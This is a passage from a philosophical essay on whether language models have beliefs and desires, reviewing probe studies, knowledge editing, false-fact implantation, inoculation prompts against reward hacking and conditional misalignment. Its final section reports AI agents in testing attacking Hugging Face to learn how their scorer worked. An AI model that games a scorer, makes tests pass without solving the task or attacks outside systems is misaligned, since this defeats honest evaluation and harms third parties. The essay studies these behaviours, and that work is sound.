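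The reply is correct, because a true description of what a system does at one level doesn't exclude other true descriptions. The argument that contingencies rule out beliefs has the same gap. But the reply shows only that a model *could* have beliefs, which is all Herrmann and Levinstein claim.

Other sceptics doubt that a model trained on words can have attitudes about anything except words. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this question tricky, but thinks that models can represent at least the structure of the world outside language and that they arguably inherit meanings from the people whose words they learned. He also considers the objection that models are too unreliable to believe anything. People give wrong answers too, and a model that gives the same wrong answer however we ask probably has a false belief. He suggests that a model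 whose answer changes with the wording of the question makes different judgements at different times.

Jay goes on believing that Sally will be at the party even after the subject changes or a different person asks him. If a model's answers depend on prompt details that are irrelevant to the question, we may be able to say what it judges in a given conversation but not what it believes.

Chalmers suggests avoiding the dispute about minds by speaking of "generalised propositional attitudes", which include any state that represents how things are or sets a goal. A thermostat has these, since it represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70. Engineers can use this notion without taking a position on whether models think. But it doesn't explain what a believer has that a thermostat lacks, which is what Bennett wanted to know.

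### Bets that a model can't collect

With people, we can learn about beliefs from bets. One method pays a person according to the probability $x$ that she announces for some event. If the event happens she gets $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars, and if it doesn't she gets $1-x^2$. If her real degree of belief is $p$, she expects

$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-x^2]$$

which is highest when $x = p$. Someone who is 70 per cent sure expects 79 cents if she announces 0.7, but only 70 cents if she announces 1. Honesty therefore pays, provided she wants money.

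Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't be paid for announcing accurate probabilities and may not care about money. A developer could use the payment formula as a reward in training, which would probably make the model's announced probabilities more accurate. But because the training would have shaped those announcements, they would be poor evidence of what the model believed before it.

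Researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can inspect and alter every number inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an inner state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to decide what to write. They set four conditions for such a state to count as a belief, and it can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy.** The state should mostly match the facts on questions whose answers we would expect the model to know, since one reason to ascribe beliefs is to explain its success. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe, a small separate program that uses a model's inner activity to classify the sentence it is processing as true or false. The probe did very well, but their sentences included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations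 to common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probe had picked up a feature that happened to accompany truth in the original sentences, as red accompanied the triangle in Reynolds's experiment.

If the model treats "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, coherence requires it to treat "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true as well, and the negation of each as false. Coherence alone is too weak a test, because being believed by most Westerners is roughly as coherent a property of sentences as being true.

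**Uniformity** requires that the same pattern of activity represent truth whether a sentence is about cities, numbers or job applicants. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the pattern seemed to differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this condition is partly for our convenience, because without it we wouldn't know where to look for the next belief. A belief could arguably be real without being easy to find, but researchers can't cite it as evidence until they find it.

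To meet the **use** criterion, the state should affect what the model writes in the way a belief would. Suppose a model, asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, chooses the umbrella. If we alter the state so that it marks "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should switch to the newspaper.

The umbrella question works because the prompt states that the user doesn't want to get wet. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but would do very different things with them. Like Jay's decision to stay at home, a language model's behaviour depends on its beliefs and desires together, so we can't fully test for use without knowing what the model is trying to do, and the four conditions don't help us find that out.

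### A log of thoughts

Chalmers's proposal, propositional interpretability, covers both beliefs and desires. Its long-term aim is "thought logging", which means recording a system's attitudes from moment to moment. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

He stresses that a list of active concepts would not be enough. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even the whole proposition is not enough, because a model might represent that banks often deny loans to members of some group either as a belief or as a goal.

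Chalmers finds that current methods achieve parts of this:

- Probes can find some propositions. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on the board game Othello and used probes to work out, from its inner activity, which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activity for one square from black to white, the model made moves that suited a white piece there.
- Combined probes can find which concepts belong together. Feng and colleagues (2024) identified names and countries separately, then detected which name went with which country, and so recovered propositions such as that Greg lives in Italy.
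- Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance. They re-describe a model's activity using a huge set of features, of which only a few are active at once. One with 34 million features, applied to the model Claude 3 Sonnet, had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Amplifying it made the model talk about the bridge obsessively. But this is a concept, not a proposition, and other bridges can also activate the feature.
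- Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives whole propositions, and sometimes goals, in plain English. But the written reasoning often misstates why the model gave its answer, and it is probably incomplete.

To train a probe, researchers have to know whether the propositions it is trained on are true, which is easy for an Othello board and much harder for the world in general. None of the methods for examining a model's internals clearly separates goals from beliefs. The proposal therefore needs the most work on desire, where reward presumably has its most interesting effects.

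Chalmers also discusses a method for changing what a model "knows", whose failures bear on opacity. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues located activity in a model called GPT-J that was crucial for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They altered that part of the model so that it produced "Rome" instead. The altered model would also advise a tourist to fly to Rome to see the tower, as if it believed the tower was there. But later researchers found that "Rome has a tower called" didn't lead to "the Eiffel Tower". Edits of this kind also seemed to depend on the word rather than the concept, because the model handled "cheese" and "fromage" separately.

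Ava had a reason to treat Hesperus and Phosphorus differently, because she thought they were two planets. Once she learns that they are one, she will conclude that Phosphorus is shining. A model that can translate "cheese" as "fromage" already has the equivalent information, but the edited fact still doesn't carry over from one word to the other. This looks more like a change in how the model continues certain strings of words than like an opaque belief. The failure with "Rome has a tower called" is weaker evidence, because people also find facts easier to recall in one direction than the other. In a fair test of opacity, researchers would tell the model that two unfamiliar names refer to the same thing, then check whether it applies what it has learned under the first name to the second.

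### Cakes at 450 degrees

These failures may reflect the editing method rather than language models in general. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of implanting a false fact in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The first was to alter the model's inner workings directly, much as Meng had. The second was to use the best of 20 persuasive prompts asserting the fact. The third was to train the model to predict some 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true and mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

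Researchers implanted 24 false facts in language models, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a golfer having turned down an offer in 2022, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. Another was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

A person who believed this about cakes would do more than repeat it, so the researchers also asked the models to write code to control a smart oven, draft safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the documents or the persuasive prompt used the false temperature in these tasks, but direct editing mostly failed to produce this result.

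The researchers challenged models that had been trained on documents containing a false claim and models that had been given the claim in a prompt. They told each model that someone had trained it on a falsehood and that it should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave it up, while those trained on documents usually kept it and even tried to persuade the second model. Letting a smaller model reason at greater length, up to about 1,200 words or word-pieces, made almost no difference.

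The model trained on the inverse-cube law of gravity was an exception. It used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Hurley's "islands of practical rationality" describe this behaviour better than saying that the model either believes the law or doesn't.

Slocum and colleagues then used probes to examine the model's internal activations. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted facts as true, whether they came from documents or prompts. For a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell true from false. These probes classified most of the false facts as false. The exceptions were the most plausible false facts implanted through documents, namely all those about events after the model's original training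 data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected a trace of that, so its success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the facts it flagged. Still, for the plausible facts, what the model writes, what its inner states represent and what predicts its conduct all agree. If we would ascribe a belief to a person on such evidence, we need a reason other than the model's performance to refuse to do so here.

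This training only involved predicting text, without any reward. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, added reward to a similar method. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a label stating its fact. They hoped the model would believe any new fact placed in such a label. Their "belief rate" is the share of answers in which the model acts on the fact without mentioning the label as its source. On simple questions about facts it hadn't trained on, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

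The model still sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" stated something, as a person following instructions might. So the researchers gave it a reward of 1 when it acted as if the fact was true and never named the label as the source, in its answer or its written reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The belief rate rose further. A model could earn this reward either by coming to believe the fact or by learning not to mention its source. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that training against their own measure makes the measure harder to trust. The reward also helped the model hold to the fact when a user challenged its answers, though less firmly than a model trained on documents about that one fact.

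They therefore examined whether words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in the model's inner activity while it answered. These words were prominent in the original model, but in the trained models a false fact in the label looked much like a true one by this measure. This is some evidence against hidden disbelief, but it doesn't establish belief, because the models could be like an actor too absorbed in a part to think "false" at every line.

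### The same conduct, with permission

In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported a result that bears more directly on the relation between content and reinforcement than any of these tests. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A model that learns to do this can then misbehave in ways that nobody rewarded. But when the training prompts included a statement that reward hacking was allowed, known as an inoculation prompt, the model generalised differently from the same rewarded conduct and showed less of the wider misbehaviour.

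A comparison with people helps explain the result. Someone who wins money by bluffing at poker doesn't usually become a liar at work, because the rules of the game allow bluffing, but someone who makes the same money by deceiving clients may well become one. What each person learns seems to depend on whether they think the conduct is allowed.

The update rule shows how a model could learn different things from the same conduct and the same reward. If $c$ is the sentence that gives permission, the two updates are

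$$R\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad R\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x, c)$$

Both updates have the same reward $R$ and response $y$, but the second makes the exploit more likely *given permission*. In the text the model first learned from, people who exploit a flaw after someone tells them they may are presumably more ordinary than people who do it without permission. So making exploits with permission more likely need not make the model write like a cheat in general.

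So a record of responses and rewards leaves out something that affected what the model learned. A behaviourist can include it, though, because Skinner insisted on specifying the situation as well as the response and the reinforcement, and the permission is part of the situation. He could fairly call it a discriminative stimulus and say that the two models learned under different contingencies. That still leaves open whether the permission had its effect because of what it *means* or because of some other feature, such as its wording or its position in the prompt.

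Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, provide evidence against the first answer. They used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so their results may not apply to training with reward. Earlier work had shown that a model trained to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Dubiński's team trained models on insecure code, obvious lies and answers in the persona of Hitler, and confirmed that an inoculation prompt in training removes this wider misbehaviour on standard questions. But the misbehaviour returned when they added the inoculation prompt to the questions. It also returned with harmless prompts of a similar form, even some that had the opposite meaning.

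Cues from training also had strong effects in their other experiments. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the training examples and the rest were benign, GPT-4o gave bad answers to under 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions. When it was told to format its answers as Python code, the figure rose to 22.3 per cent, even though that formatting doesn't make dangerous advice more acceptable.

If the model had learned "this is all right because they said so", a prompt that withdraws permission should not trigger misbehaviour. The result doesn't establish that the form of the sentence controls the behaviour, as red controlled one pigeon's pecking, though a behaviourist could reasonably read it that way. A sentence and its negation also share a topic, and topic is part of a sentence's meaning. The result also concerns what triggers misbehaviour after training, not why permission changed the training.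 And Dubiński and colleagues found less of this misbehaviour when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples that included reasoning, two conditions that probably hold in Anthropic's training with reward.

To separate the effect of the permission's meaning from that of its wording, experimenters could train some models with many paraphrases of it, in several languages, and others with prohibitions worded almost identically. If the paraphrases all had one effect and the prohibitions another, the best short description of the difference would use the that-clause "that the conduct is allowed". We used a that-clause in the same way to group the robbery victims who heard about the toy guns in English, in Welsh and in code. At present, the permission result is good evidence that reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns, but much weaker evidence that the model understands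 permission as such.

### What OpenAI's agents were after

Investigators already have to ascribe motives to such systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research studied the agents' conduct and recorded reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they concluded that the attack seemed primarily motivated by understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

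Their explanation has the form people use to explain one another's behaviour. Many of the agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so an answer would have been of little use to them. They also falsely believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. How the scorer actually worked would therefore not explain why the agents took such trouble over this check, although past training on other tasks might.

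The evidence for the motive comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which Chalmers warns can misstate the real causes. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents were interested in manipulating this reasoning, which makes it more credible, but an agent can be sincere, in whatever sense applies to it, and still be wrong about why it acts. The agents' activity against Hugging Face also fell after they had found little useful information about the scorer. That fits the proposed motive, but many of their runs had also ended by then.

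Several other motives could explain much of the same behaviour. The agents might have wanted a high score, and wanted to know about the scorer only as a means to getting one. They might have wanted to help the other agents, and the investigators found that they were generally inclined to do so. As with the coin and the end of the level, training could have rewarded all of these motives equally.

Researchers could use outcome devaluation to test which goal the agents have. In a sealed simulation, they could make one outcome worthless and leave the others unchanged. Agents that want to understand the scorer should lose interest once they have a full description of it. Agents that want a high score should use the description to get one, but stop if they learn that nobody will score this run. Agents that want to help other agents should continue as long as the others stand to benefit. Researchers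 could also look for an inner state that represents the supposed goal and test whether altering it changes what the agents pursue.

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover how an agent's reasoning developed and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The training record could show where a tendency came from. But a run that rewarded agents for high scores, however they got them, would have strengthened both curiosity about scorers and a desire for high scores, so investigators would still need the simulation to tell which the agents had.
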